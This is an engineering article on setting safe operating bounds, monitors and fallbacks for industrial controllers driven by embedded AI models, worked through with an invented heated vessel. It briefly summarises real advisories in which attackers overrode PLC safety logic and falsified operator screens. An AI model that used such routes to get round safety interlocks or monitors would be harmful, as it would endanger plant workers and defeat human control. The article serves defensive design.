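# Safe operating bounds for industrial devices with built-in AI: detecting model drift, model changes and compromise, and falling back safely

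## OT devices with built-in AI models and what a safe operating bound is

Operational technology (OT) consists of programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. It runs boilers, waterworks, chemical plants and power grids, where a wrong command can injure people or wreck machinery. Information technology (IT), by contrast, handles work such as a company's mail and accounts. Some OT devices now contain a trained machine-learning model, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to past data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Such an embedded model runs on the device or on a computer attached to it, and may forecast demand, flag a worn pump or move a valve.

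A safe operating bound is a limit that, when crossed, triggers a preset response, such as an alarm or a return to control without AI. The limit can apply to the process, the model's outputs or the model's condition. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) calls for such bounds but does not explain how to set them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published this guidance on 3 December 2025.

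### A heated vessel and its controls

The example throughout is a small invented plant that must keep a vessel of liquid at 80 °C. A sensor measures the temperature, and an embedded model sets the position of the heating valve once every second. If the liquid reaches 95 °C, a safety instrumented system, which is separate from the ordinary controls, shuts off the heating. The plant's engineers have worked out that the temperature cannot credibly rise faster than 0.1 °C per second.

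With those figures, uncontrolled heating that starts from 80 °C reaches the trip in

(95 − 80) °C ÷ 0.1 °C per second = 150 seconds.

In that time the model issues 150 valve commands, and every ten seconds of delay in the response reduces the 15 °C margin by up to 1 °C. If an operator needs two minutes to notice an alarm, find the cause and act, the vessel could reach 92 °C by then.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the parts of a control loop, and the vessel has all of them. The sensor turns a physical property into a signal. A controller compares the signal with a setpoint, the value the process should have (here 80 °C), and works out a command. An actuator, here the valve, carries out the command, the temperature changes, and the sensor measures again. Loops can nest, so that the result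 of one loop becomes the setpoint of another. A model can therefore influence a process by changing a setpoint, without commanding an actuator directly.

The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeats one routine, called the scan cycle. It reads its inputs, runs its program, writes its outputs and starts again, commonly within milliseconds. Engineers often write the program in ladder logic, a notation that looks like a wiring diagram of relays. They can trace by hand which command a given set of readings will produce, which they can't do with a trained model. The program and a model can still share a device. The vessel's model produces one number each second, and the PLC program, which completes many scans in between, either passes that number to the valve or holds it back.

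The supervisory systems sit above the PLC. Operators watch the process and change setpoints on a screen called a human-machine interface. The system behind the screen is a distributed control system if the equipment is on one site, or a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system if it is spread along a pipeline or across a city. Supervision can be much slower than control. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of how often a SCADA control centre collects data from its field devices. At 60 seconds, the vessel could warm by 6 °C between readings, so a limit that has to stop fast heating belongs close to the valve.

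CISA and its partners sort uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a common scheme that divides a plant into levels, from field equipment up to business offices. The last column shows where the parts of the invented vessel fit in these levels.

| Level | Equipment | Typical uses of models | In the heated vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Temperature sensor, heating valve |
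| 1, local control | PLCs and similar controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state | The PLC and the embedded model |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble | The operator's screen |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators | The record of temperatures and valve positions |
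| 4 and 5, business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents for business processes, analysis of exported plant data | Production planning |

Most of these models classify, forecast or advise. The vessel's model is riskier because its output reaches an actuator with no person in between. CISA and its partners urge caution with such active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

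An operator may also acquire a model unintentionally. The agencies note that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that it may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to demand explicit details of the AI features, a list of the software components and the location where the models are hosted. They also advise buyers to settle the conditions under which the operator can switch the AI features off. This last item matters most for a safe operating bound, because a fallback (the non-AI control, manual operation or shutdown that takes over from the model) only works if the operator can disable the model.

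### What the agencies asked for

CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI signed the guidance for the United States, alongside the national cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies credit contributions from the oil company BP, from five vendors of network or security products (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks), and from unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations. The guidance is voluntary and does not override any existing legal duty.

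Its requests about bounds appear in three sections. In section 3.4, on regulation, the agencies tell operators to identify and deploy thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds. In section 4.1, on monitoring, they first ask operators to keep an inventory of the AI components and whatever relies on them, and a log of their inputs and outputs. Operators should then establish a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that they know when to do maintenance or restore from a backup. The agencies add in the same section that bounds should detect AI drift, model changes that affect safety and performance, or security risks. Under section 4.2, on failure, AI systems should fail gracefully, without disrupting critical operations, and operators should add the new failure states to their existing safety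 and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI.

Little about falling back safely is specific to AI. NIST advised in 2023 that an OT system should be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, and from there to manual operation. The newer element is that the reason for stepping down may be a model that is still running and producing plausible numbers.

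The agencies add that software safety thresholds can shift "from setpoints to anomaly detection" as an operator's processes mature. They evidently use "setpoints" to mean fixed limits, not control targets. Anomaly detection compares current behaviour with a learned or calculated model of normal behaviour. At 84 °C the vessel is far below its trip temperature, so a fixed limit might well not flag it, but anomaly detection could flag that the temperature is still rising five minutes after the heating valve shut.

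Marcus Fowler, chief executive of Darktrace Federal, is quoted in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* calling the shift from static thresholds to behaviour-based oversight "essential". That goes further than the guidance, in which thresholds "can" shift, and only as processes mature. Darktrace sells anomaly detection and contributed to the guidance. Fixed limits are worth keeping in any case, because an anomaly detector is often a trained model too and can drift like the one it monitors, whereas the temperature at which a vessel becomes dangerous follows from its chemistry and construction.

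None of this tells the vessel's engineers at what temperature to take control away from the model, how large an error to tolerate and for how long, or what should take over. The guidance's figures come from a hypothetical business case for predicting generator failures, with goals such as 25% less downtime. Its one worked example of monitoring is for a predictive maintenance system that can only read plant data. CISA and its partners name statistical process control as a way to flag unusual downtime predictions from that system, but do not give a threshold. A planner has time to question a bad maintenance forecast, but the vessel's valve moves within a second.

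The list of key mitigations that the NSA (2025) issued on the same day includes fail-safe mechanisms but does not mention the bounds by name. The agencies observe that current AI standards mostly suit IT settings. NIST has started work that is closer to what is needed. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announces a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Its examples include plant monitoring systems that are themselves monitored for changes "outside verified regions of validity", and it lists graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the requirements to address. The note, dated April 2026, invites contributions and offers no method yet.

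### One phrase, two kinds of limit

The term "safe operating bound" suggests a limit on what a device does to the plant, such as a maximum vessel temperature. Such a limit can detect overheating but not model drift. To find drift or a changed model, an operator has to monitor evidence about the model, such as how its errors develop or whether the device still runs the software version that the engineers approved.

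A limit on the physical process works without anyone having to foresee or diagnose the cause of a fault. If the vessel overheats, a temperature limit responds in the same way whether the model has gone wrong, the valve has stuck open or somebody has typed the wrong setpoint. Limits on the model's outputs share this advantage, because a cap on the valve opening holds no matter why the model produced a high number. But waiting for a temperature limit to respond uses up part of the 150 seconds, because the liquid has to warm before it can cross the limit. The limit also needs an accurate measurement. If the sensor reads 10 °C low, the screen shows 80 °C while the liquid is at 90 °C, and at the fastest rise only 50 seconds remain.

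Monitoring the model can reveal a problem well before the process reaches a limit. Suppose the valve opening needed to keep the vessel at 80 °C gradually rises over several weeks, moving away from the values in the training data. The temperature is still correct, so no process limit trips, but the model is moving into conditions in which nobody has tested it. Engineers who see this trend can plan a repair or retrain the model before it makes a serious error.

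But this evidence is indirect. A new software version may differ from the approved one only in the wording of a menu, and a model with unfamiliar inputs may still choose good valve positions. Bounds on the model's condition will therefore sometimes cause a false trip, a fallback when nothing was wrong. CISA and its partners count unnecessary downtime and distracted operators among the risks of faulty AI alarms. They also want operators to know how the number of false positives compares with the number of real faults. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is sound either, because a fault may not show up in the evidence that the engineers chose to monitor. For a model that moves an actuator, the sensible reading of the guidance is that both kinds of limit are necessary, and that the process limit must work even when the evidence about the model is missing or wrong.

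### Drift, model change and compromise

Drift is a change over time in the data or the process that makes an unchanged model less accurate. CISA and its partners attribute it to data that the original training data did not represent, and add that changes to a production process can also affect a model's performance. In the vessel, deposits might build up on the heating surface over some months, so that a given valve opening delivers less heat than it did when the engineers collected their training data. The model still applies the old relation, so the liquid runs cool. Cleaning can cause the more dangerous error. If the engineers trained the model on data from a dirty surface, every valve opening after cleaning delivers more heat than it did in that data.

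A model change is any alteration or replacement of the model, its preprocessing (the steps that convert raw readings into the model's inputs) or its runtime software, authorised or not. Suppose the vendor of the vessel's controller sends out a routine update whose preprocessing expects temperatures in Fahrenheit. The sensor still reports in Celsius and sends 80. The software interprets this as 80 °F, about 27 °C, and the model opens the valve wide as if the vessel were cold. The trained model file may be unchanged, and no attacker was involved. Drift caused by deposits gives the engineers months to respond, but this fault can start the 150 seconds on the first cycle after the update.

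Compromise means that an attacker controls or manipulates the device, its software or its data. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory updated in July, describes a real case, although it involved ordinary PLC programs and no embedded model. At one US victim, attackers loaded a malicious project file (the file that contains the PLC's program) onto a controller. They kept the logic for downstream functions and added logic that overrode the instructions responsible for safe operating parameters. Across the campaign, the attackers also manipulated the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning to staff. Some victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss.

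The attackers in this case targeted the bounds themselves. A process limit responds to overheating from any cause, unless the limit has been removed or the reading it depends on has been falsified. If the vessel's only temperature limit were a few lines of code in the same PLC that runs the model, an intruder who could rewrite the model could also rewrite the limit.

The threat involves more than one group of attackers and more than one make of controller. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from August, warns of attackers who use AI to write exploitation scripts and disguise them as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts can read and write a PLC's memory, configuration and ladder logic, and the targeted PLCs include safety controllers. The NSA and its partners judge that the attackers are still doing reconnaissance and developing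 their capabilities, so the advisory is not yet evidence of damage.

Drift, model changes and compromise can overlap. An attacker can compromise a device by replacing its model, which is also a model change, or by feeding the existing model false temperatures, which may look like drift. Engineers still have to tell the three apart because the repairs differ. They correct drift with fresh data and perhaps a retrained model, and a bad update by restoring the last approved version. After a compromise, nobody should rely on the device's own logs, screens or limits until someone has checked them independently. The investigation may take days, but the vessel's heating has to be brought under control within 150 seconds, usually before anyone knows which of the three occurred.

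## Deciding what the model may control

The vessel's engineers therefore have to work out in advance how much damage a wrong output could do. That depends first on the model's authority, meaning how directly its output controls the valve.

### Four levels of authority

A model with read-only authority receives a copy of the plant's data and cannot send anything back. At the vessel, it might forecast when the heating surface will need cleaning. If the forecast is wrong, the plant cleans too early or heats poorly for a few weeks. The most important bound is on the connection between the model and the plant network. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the network without giving the AI lasting access to it, so that a compromised model does not give attackers a way in. Engineers also need to compare the forecasts with what happens later, because a poor forecast has no immediate,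 noticeable effect.

A model can also recommend a setting, which an operator enters or rejects. This adds safety only if the operator has the time and information to disagree. Nobody can judge the 86,400 valve positions that the vessel's model produces in a day, so here it could only recommend something slower, such as an hourly change of setpoint. After months of good recommendations, an operator may also enter a bad one without checking it. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor. The control system should refuse entries outside a set range, and each recommendation should expire so that operators don't enter outdated settings.

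A model with setpoint authority sends a setpoint directly to a conventional controller, which moves the valve. This is usually a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which calculates its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed at which the error is changing. If the model stops, the PID controller can hold the last good setpoint and still correct for disturbances. But if the model sends a setpoint of 94 °C instead of 80 °C, the controller will heat the liquid to 94 °C just as accurately. The setpoint therefore needs a permitted range, a limit on how fast it may change and a time after which the controller ignores an old value.

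Under direct command, only the PLC program stands between the model and the valve. An error takes effect within a second, and a frozen or wildly swinging output reaches the equipment without being smoothed. This level of control needs limits on every command and on the process, checks on the model's condition, and a fallback that is always ready.

The model's own confidence is not an adequate check. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it was not trained on. They describe a system in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine can refuse any that break a hard limit, and a validated physical calculation decides. They work for the company that develops the system, and their strongest evidence comes from engineering simulations and space tracking. Several of the mechanisms are still research targets in reactor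 control, their closest case to an industrial plant.

Engineers should give the model the lowest level of authority that does the job. If a PID controller holds the vessel at 80 °C well enough, a model that only adjusts the setpoint may bring most of the benefit. Suppose PID control is safe here but wastes steam because the incoming liquid varies, so the plant wants to give the model direct command. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, advises companies to start by having the model only give advice, and to compare that advice with what actually happens. Companies should widen the model's authority only if they have a tested way back to manual control.

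### A distillation column under AI control

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber producer, followed a similar sequence at its Yokkaichi plant for a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had been adjusting two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the company deliberately left alone the loops where PID control already worked.

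The control system maker Yokogawa supplied a model based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The model learned on a simulator that the team had built from plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the distributed control system. After that, the model set the two valves itself for 35 days from 17 January 2022. No operator took over in that time, and no product missed its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% less steam use than under manual control, and ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. ENEOS now reports more than four years of operation without problems related to the model.

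The model had direct command within rule-based limits, and the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) stayed active. Operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control. Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* add that the plant has safety instrumentation. One recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Having to ask permission delays the response, so a plant should settle beforehand that anyone on shift may switch the model off.

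The record is encouraging, but it comes from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. None of these accounts gives the numerical limits or the number of times operators have stopped the AI since 2022. They also differ on whether the model changed. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. Its case study describes a new, more stable version that began operating after a shutdown, in April 2022. The four years may therefore cover more than one version. The column is also slow, so people who adjust valves every 15 minutes may well have time to notice a problem and step in, while the vessel's operator may not.

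Yokogawa has since given several cooperating AI agents direct control of acid gas removal, the step that strips corrosive gases from natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that the company announced this in October 2025. Training again began on a simulator. Yokogawa then introduced the agents in three phases and, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, connected them to its production control system to use the existing plant's safety functions. Petroleum Australia's *Yokogawa implements AI agents at Aramco's Fahili gas plant* reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases. These savings don't show how well the safety functions would protect the plant if something failed.

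### From a wrong output to a hazard

Engineers decide what protection must stay in place by working out how a wrong output could hurt someone. Many plants use a hazard and operability study, in which a team applies words such as "more", "less" and "late" to each flow or signal and identifies the consequences. The method also suits a model's output, because the team doesn't need to know how the model produced it.

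| Deviation in the valve command | Possible cause | Effect on the vessel | Protection if the model and its monitor both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| More: valve too far open | Newly cleaned heating surface, bad update, attacker | Liquid overheats, at up to 0.1 °C per second | Safety instrumented system |
| Less: valve too far shut | Deposits on the heating surface | Liquid cools and the product spoils | None needed for safety |
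| Late: old command stays in force | Software hangs | Liquid overheats if less cold liquid flows in | Safety instrumented system |
| Unsteady: valve swings back and forth | Poor retraining | Valve wears and may later stick open | Safety instrumented system with its own shut-off valve |
| Correct for a false reading | Sensor reads 10 °C low | Liquid overheats while the screen shows 80 °C | Safety instrumented system with its own sensor |

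The engineers should assume that the model can send any command that its connection to the valve permits, at the worst moment, and keep sending it until something stops it. They should leave in the rows that seem unlikely, because they have no long record of this model's failures and an attacker could pick the worst one.

Next they need the process safety time, which runs from the fault to the hazardous event if no protection acts. Suppose that at 110 °C the liquid gives off vapour faster than the vent can release it. From 80 °C, the process safety time is

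(110 − 80) °C ÷ 0.1 °C per second = 300 seconds.

If the model may let the liquid reach 85 °C in normal running, only 250 seconds remain from there to the hazard at 110 °C. The trip at 95 °C comes halfway through the 300 seconds. Suppose the sensor, the logic and the closing valve together take 20 seconds, in which the liquid warms by 2 °C, and heat stored in the metal adds another 4 °C. The temperature then peaks at 101 °C, 9 °C below the hazard. If an operator instead responded to an alarm at 95 °C and needed two minutes, the liquid would reach 107 °C and the stored heat would take it to 111 °C, past the hazard, so a person cannot replace the automatic trip here.

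The trip also has to be reliable enough. Suppose the engineers assume one dangerous series of commands a year, which is deliberately pessimistic, and the owners accept one resulting accident in 5,000 years. The protection may then fail no more than once in 5,000 demands. IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants, lets designers claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a protective function in an ordinary control system. If the monitor, the component that checks the bounds, qualifies for the full tenfold reduction, the safety instrumented system may fail once in 500 demands. Otherwise, the safety instrumented system must meet the 1-in-5,000 limit alone. This raises its required safety integrity level (SIL) from SIL 2 to SIL 3, which usually means more duplicate equipment and stricter testing.

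A monitor that runs on the same PLC as the model should get no credit for reducing risk, since one crash or one intruder could disable both. The vessel's engineers would have to pay for SIL 3 or move the monitor to separate hardware. A narrower heating pipe would be cheaper than either. If it halved the fastest rate of temperature rise, the process safety time would double to 600 seconds, and no software fault could undo that. We assume, however, that this vessel needs its full heating power at start-up, so the earlier figures still apply.

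### Keeping the safety system separate

The safety instrumented system can make up for a failed model only if the same fault does not disable both. For example, if both rely on a sensor that reads 10 °C low, the trip acts when the liquid is really at 105 °C. The 6 °C of further warming then takes the vessel to 111 °C, past the hazardous temperature, even though the trip worked as designed.

If the model and the trip logic share a processor, a model that overloads or crashes it can stop the trip logic too. If they share software, the same bug or security vulnerability can affect both. Duplicating the software does not help, because each copy has the same faults. Drawing on experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, Grosvenor and colleagues describe such shared faults as the dominant concern about simultaneous failures, and diverse design as the established defence. Engineers should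 also program the two systems from separate computers, particularly as attackers already target safety controllers.

Many plants do not separate control and safety this strictly. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for functional safety, notes that older safety systems were typically independent, with no connection to the control system. Integrated systems, in which the two share engineering tools, are becoming more widespread. In a few "common" designs, control and safety functions run in the same logic solver, the computer that decides when to trip. These designs keep the inputs and outputs for control and safety separate, and some have separate processors of different design.

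IEC 61511 does not rule out sharing components between the control and safety systems. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, describes "immediate backpedaling" in the standard's clauses on separation. A safety system that shares no sensors, processor or software with the model therefore goes beyond the minimum, which is a sensible precaution because nobody can list the model's failures in advance.

The vessel needs a second temperature sensor, a safety controller and a shut-off valve, all with their own wiring and regular tests. Staff may have to learn another set of tools, and each extra part can fail in a way that stops the heating when nothing is wrong. The plant can get more use out of the safety sensor by sending a copy of its reading to the monitor, which can compare it with the control sensor's reading. This link should be one-way, so that nothing can pass from the monitor to the safety system.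 After a trip, the heating should stay off until a person resets it, whatever the model commands.

### Standards and law in late 2026

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current. Voting on its successor closed on 13 November 2026, but the IEC (2026) lists it as in development. The current main part of IEC 61511 dates from 2016, with a 2017 amendment, and the IEC (2026) was still selling that version in February.

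The new IEC 61508 will address AI mainly by sorting software into technology classes. Roughly, engineers can assess class I software with existing safety methods, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods exists for class III. BSI's 2025 draft of the general part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class II software only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It is less clear whether the standard will cover class III, because BSI's draft of the software part lists it as covered, whereas the draft of the general part mentions it only in connection with the hardware that runs such software. The draft of the general part also requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis.

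The extra requirements are not yet final. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1 of TS 22440 as a project, and the ISO/IEC comment period on a draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. For now, engineers have ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which gives guidance but sets no requirements. It covers both AI inside a safety function and non-AI safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. Non-AI protection is currently much easier to justify. The vessel's trip contains no learned software, so its engineers can assess it under the existing standards. They don't have to prove that the model is safe because they claim no risk reduction for it.

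The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with powered moving parts, so it applies to an industrial robot but may not cover a plain heated vessel. A control system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must not take a machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may then change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data on their safety-related decisions, to be kept for a year, and a log of safety software versions must cover five years.

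A machine-learning safety component with self-evolving behaviour also needs an assessment by an outside body, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. However, the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, according to Cristal Standards' *Distribution Warehouse With Automated Guided Vehicles And Robots Working On Conveyor Belt* (2025). A model that keeps learning in service clearly qualifies. It is debatable whether a model frozen after training does, so a manufacturer should settle the question with the assessor before basing a design on the answer.

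The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moves the technical rules for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. Under the amended AI Act, AI used solely to optimise performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If a wrong command could injure someone, a manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling the controller an optimiser. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, adds that the regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, but its essential safety requirements apply in full without them.

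## Setting limits on the process and on the model's outputs

The engineers add limits below the vessel's 95 °C safety trip, with milder responses. If the trip were the only limit, every serious error by the model would stop production, and every stop would depend on the plant's last automatic protection.

### Five limits in order

| Limit | In the heated vessel | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
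| Equipment design limit | 110 °C | The vent can no longer release the vapour fast enough |
| Safety trip | 95 °C | The safety instrumented system shuts off the heating |
| Switch limit, where the model loses control | 90.5 °C | The monitor hands the valve to the fallback |
| Alarm | 87 °C | An operator investigates |
| Normal range | 75 to 85 °C | The model controls the valve |

Engineers set these limits starting with the highest. Here they already know the design limit and the trip, so they set the switch limit next. It must be far enough below 95 °C for the fallback to stop the temperature rise before the vessel trips. The normal range depends on what the product needs and how much the temperature usually varies.

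The alarm has to be set between the normal range and the switch limit, which leaves little choice of temperature. At the fastest rise of 0.1 °C per second, the liquid goes from 87 °C to 90.5 °C in 35 seconds, but an operator needs about two minutes to respond. Giving that much warning would mean setting the alarm at 78.5 °C, which is below the setpoint. The alarm is therefore only useful for slower rises, such as 0.02 °C per second, which gives the operator almost three minutes.

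Some designs use fewer limits. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) takes the safe operating range of a water treatment testbed directly from the testbed's documented alarm thresholds, for example a tank level between 500 and 800 mm. It counts a violation when a value is outside its range in two consecutive readings, one second apart. Existing alarm thresholds are a convenient starting point, but they may not leave room for a fallback to act, so the switch limit needs its own calculation.

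### The margin below the trip

Suppose the temperature reading reaches the switch limit while the heating is at full power. The liquid may already be slightly hotter than the reading. It keeps warming until the fallback's command takes effect, and then a little longer because of the heat in the metal. The highest temperature it reaches must not exceed the trip, so the switch limit has to lie below the trip by at least

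margin = fastest rise × total delay + overshoot after fallback + sensor error.

The total delay runs from when the liquid crosses the limit to when the valve has closed. Suppose the vessel's sensor lags the liquid by 3 seconds, the next reading comes up to 1 second later, the monitor waits 2 seconds to confirm that the reading was not a stray value, and the valve takes 4 seconds to close. The total delay is then up to 10 seconds.

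The overshoot is 3 °C. It occurs when the heating surface is 20 °C hotter than usual, the most that a fully open valve produces, while cold liquid still flows in. (The 4 °C assumed after a trip allows for the inflow stopping as well.) The monitor and the trip use different sensors, so the error that matters is the largest ordinary difference between their readings, here 0.5 °C. The margin is then

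0.1 °C per second × 10 seconds + 3 °C + 0.5 °C = 4.5 °C,

and the switch limit is 95 − 4.5 = 90.5 °C. This is the highest value that works, because in the worst case the liquid just reaches the trip. Engineers who want something in reserve could round it down to 90 °C.

Now suppose the engineers want fewer false trips and make the monitor wait 52 seconds for confirmation instead of 2. The total delay becomes 60 seconds and the margin

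0.1 °C per second × 60 seconds + 3 °C + 0.5 °C = 9.5 °C,

which lowers the switch limit to 85.5 °C. That is half a degree above the normal range, so there is no room for a useful alarm, and an ordinary fluctuation could take control away from the model. The longer wait was supposed to prevent exactly that. For this vessel, a short delay and a high limit are better.

A short delay also makes the limit less sensitive to errors in the estimated fastest rise. If the true fastest rise is 0.12 °C per second, perhaps because someone has cleaned the heating surface, the switch limit should be 0.2 °C lower with a 10-second delay. With a 60-second delay it should be 1.2 °C lower, at 84.3 °C, which is inside the normal range.

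The 0.5 °C margin covers ordinary inaccuracy but not a broken sensor that reads 10 °C low. Covering that fault would require a margin about 10 °C larger, so it is better to detect the broken sensor with the plausibility checks described below.

### Limits on each valve command

The switch limit responds only once the liquid is too hot. Limits on the model's output can stop some errors before they warm the liquid. The PLC program applies these output limits between the model and the valve.

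A good source for such code is *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of 20 practices for people who program PLCs. According to *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices Available Now*, the practices are based on what PLCs can typically do with their limited computing power, rather than adapted from rules for ordinary IT software. The list does not cover embedded models. Under its eighth practice, the PLC should check values that an operator types on a screen, even if the screen has already checked them, because an attacker can bypass the screen and write to the PLC directly. The same reasoning applies to a model's output, which the PLC program also receives as a number from outside.

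In the practice's example, a value must lie between 0 and 100, and the PLC replaces anything else with 0. More generally, the program should substitute either a harmless default or the last correct value, and record the event. MITRE's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023) adds the option of putting the process into a known safe state. Whether a substitute is harmless depends on the equipment. A value of 0 safely closes the vessel's heating valve, but on a cooling valve it would cut off the cooling.

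For the vessel, the program could look like this, with 0 for a closed valve and 100 for a fully open one:

```
Valid := (ModelValve >= 0.0) AND (ModelValve <= 100.0);
IF Valid THEN
    Request := MIN(ModelValve, MaxOpening);
END_IF;
IF Request > ValveOut + MaxStep THEN
    ValveOut := ValveOut + MaxStep;
ELSE
    ValveOut := Request;
END_IF;
```

The first line tests whether the number is possible. If the model sends 140, the program ignores it and keeps the previous request. Reducing 140 to 100 instead would let a clearly faulty output open the valve fully. Because the test checks that the value is inside the range, it also rejects "not a number", a special value that a failed calculation can produce. On controllers that follow the usual floating-point standard, any comparison with this value is false, so a test for values below 0 or above 100 would miss it.

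`MaxOpening` is the output clamp, which caps requests that are possible but larger than the process needs. Suppose a 40% opening holds the vessel at 80 °C, and each further percentage point warms the liquid by 0.1 °C per minute. A fully open valve then warms it by 6 °C per minute, or 0.1 °C per second as before. If the program caps the opening at 70%, except during start-up from cold, the fastest rise is halved to 3 °C per minute. The engineers should not use this lower rate to calculate the switch limit if the clamp runs on the same PLC as the model and could fail with it.

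`MaxStep` is the rate-of-change limit. If the valve may open by no more than 2 percentage points per second, a jump from 40% to 70% takes 15 seconds, and the liquid warms by about 0.4 °C in that time instead of 0.75 °C. The benefit is small in this slow process, but the limit also reduces valve wear when the output swings wildly. The limit applies only to opening, because a valve at 70% would otherwise need 35 seconds to shut, and the 10-second delay used to set the switch limit would be too short. The program should calculate `MaxStep` from the actual elapsed time, since a fixed step per scan gives a different rate when the scan time changes.

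A separate timer has to switch control to the fallback if no valid value arrives for three seconds, whether the model has crashed or is sending invalid values. Holding the previous request for that long warms the liquid by at most 0.3 °C.

None of these checks catches a model that sends 65% when 40% is right, because 65% is a possible value, it is below the cap, and the output may have risen to it slowly. At 65%, the liquid would warm by 2.5 °C per minute until the alarm sounded and the monitor intervened.

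### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check compares signals that are physically related. Industrial controllers allow more of these checks than office software does. Dale Peterson's *Its Out Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021) gives the example of paired open and closed signals, which cannot both be true at the same time. If the signals show the vessel's valve as both open and closed, a switch or wire has failed or somebody is tampering with the signals.

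The heat balance offers a stronger check. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* recommends comparing the heat that a burner adds with the rise in temperature. If the vessel's valve stays 10 percentage points above its balance opening for five minutes, the liquid should warm by about 5 °C. If the sensor shows a rise of only 1 °C, the sensor may be stuck, the valve may not have moved, deposits may cover the heating surface, or more cold liquid may be flowing in. The check shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

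The acceptable mismatch depends on how accurate the measurements are. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues independently test a learned model of their water testbed by comparing each tank's change in volume with its inflow minus its outflow. The inlet valve nominally delivers 2.5 cubic metres per hour and the pump removes 1.8, so the tank should gain 0.7 per hour when both are running. Their threshold for a mismatch is 0.35 cubic metres per hour, about 14% of the nominal inflow. The check misses smaller errors, which could add up to more than 8 cubic metres over a day.

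A balance of changes also misses a constant error. If the sensor has always read 10 °C low, its reading still rises by the expected 5 °C. The comparison with the safety system's sensor can reveal this fault. A sudden 10 °C drop in the reading is easy to spot without that comparison, because the liquid cannot cool that fast.

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* also suggests timing physical movements and raising an alarm if one takes much too long or finishes too soon. For the vessel, this protects the margin calculation, because the 90.5 °C limit assumes that the valve closes in 4 seconds. If the valve starts to stick and takes 14 seconds, the total delay is 20 seconds and the limit should be 89.5 °C. A timer on the valve's travel would reveal this before an emergency. An alarm for unexpected inactivity can catch a temperature reading that hasn't changed for ten minutes, which hardly ever happens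 with a real sensor in a heated liquid.

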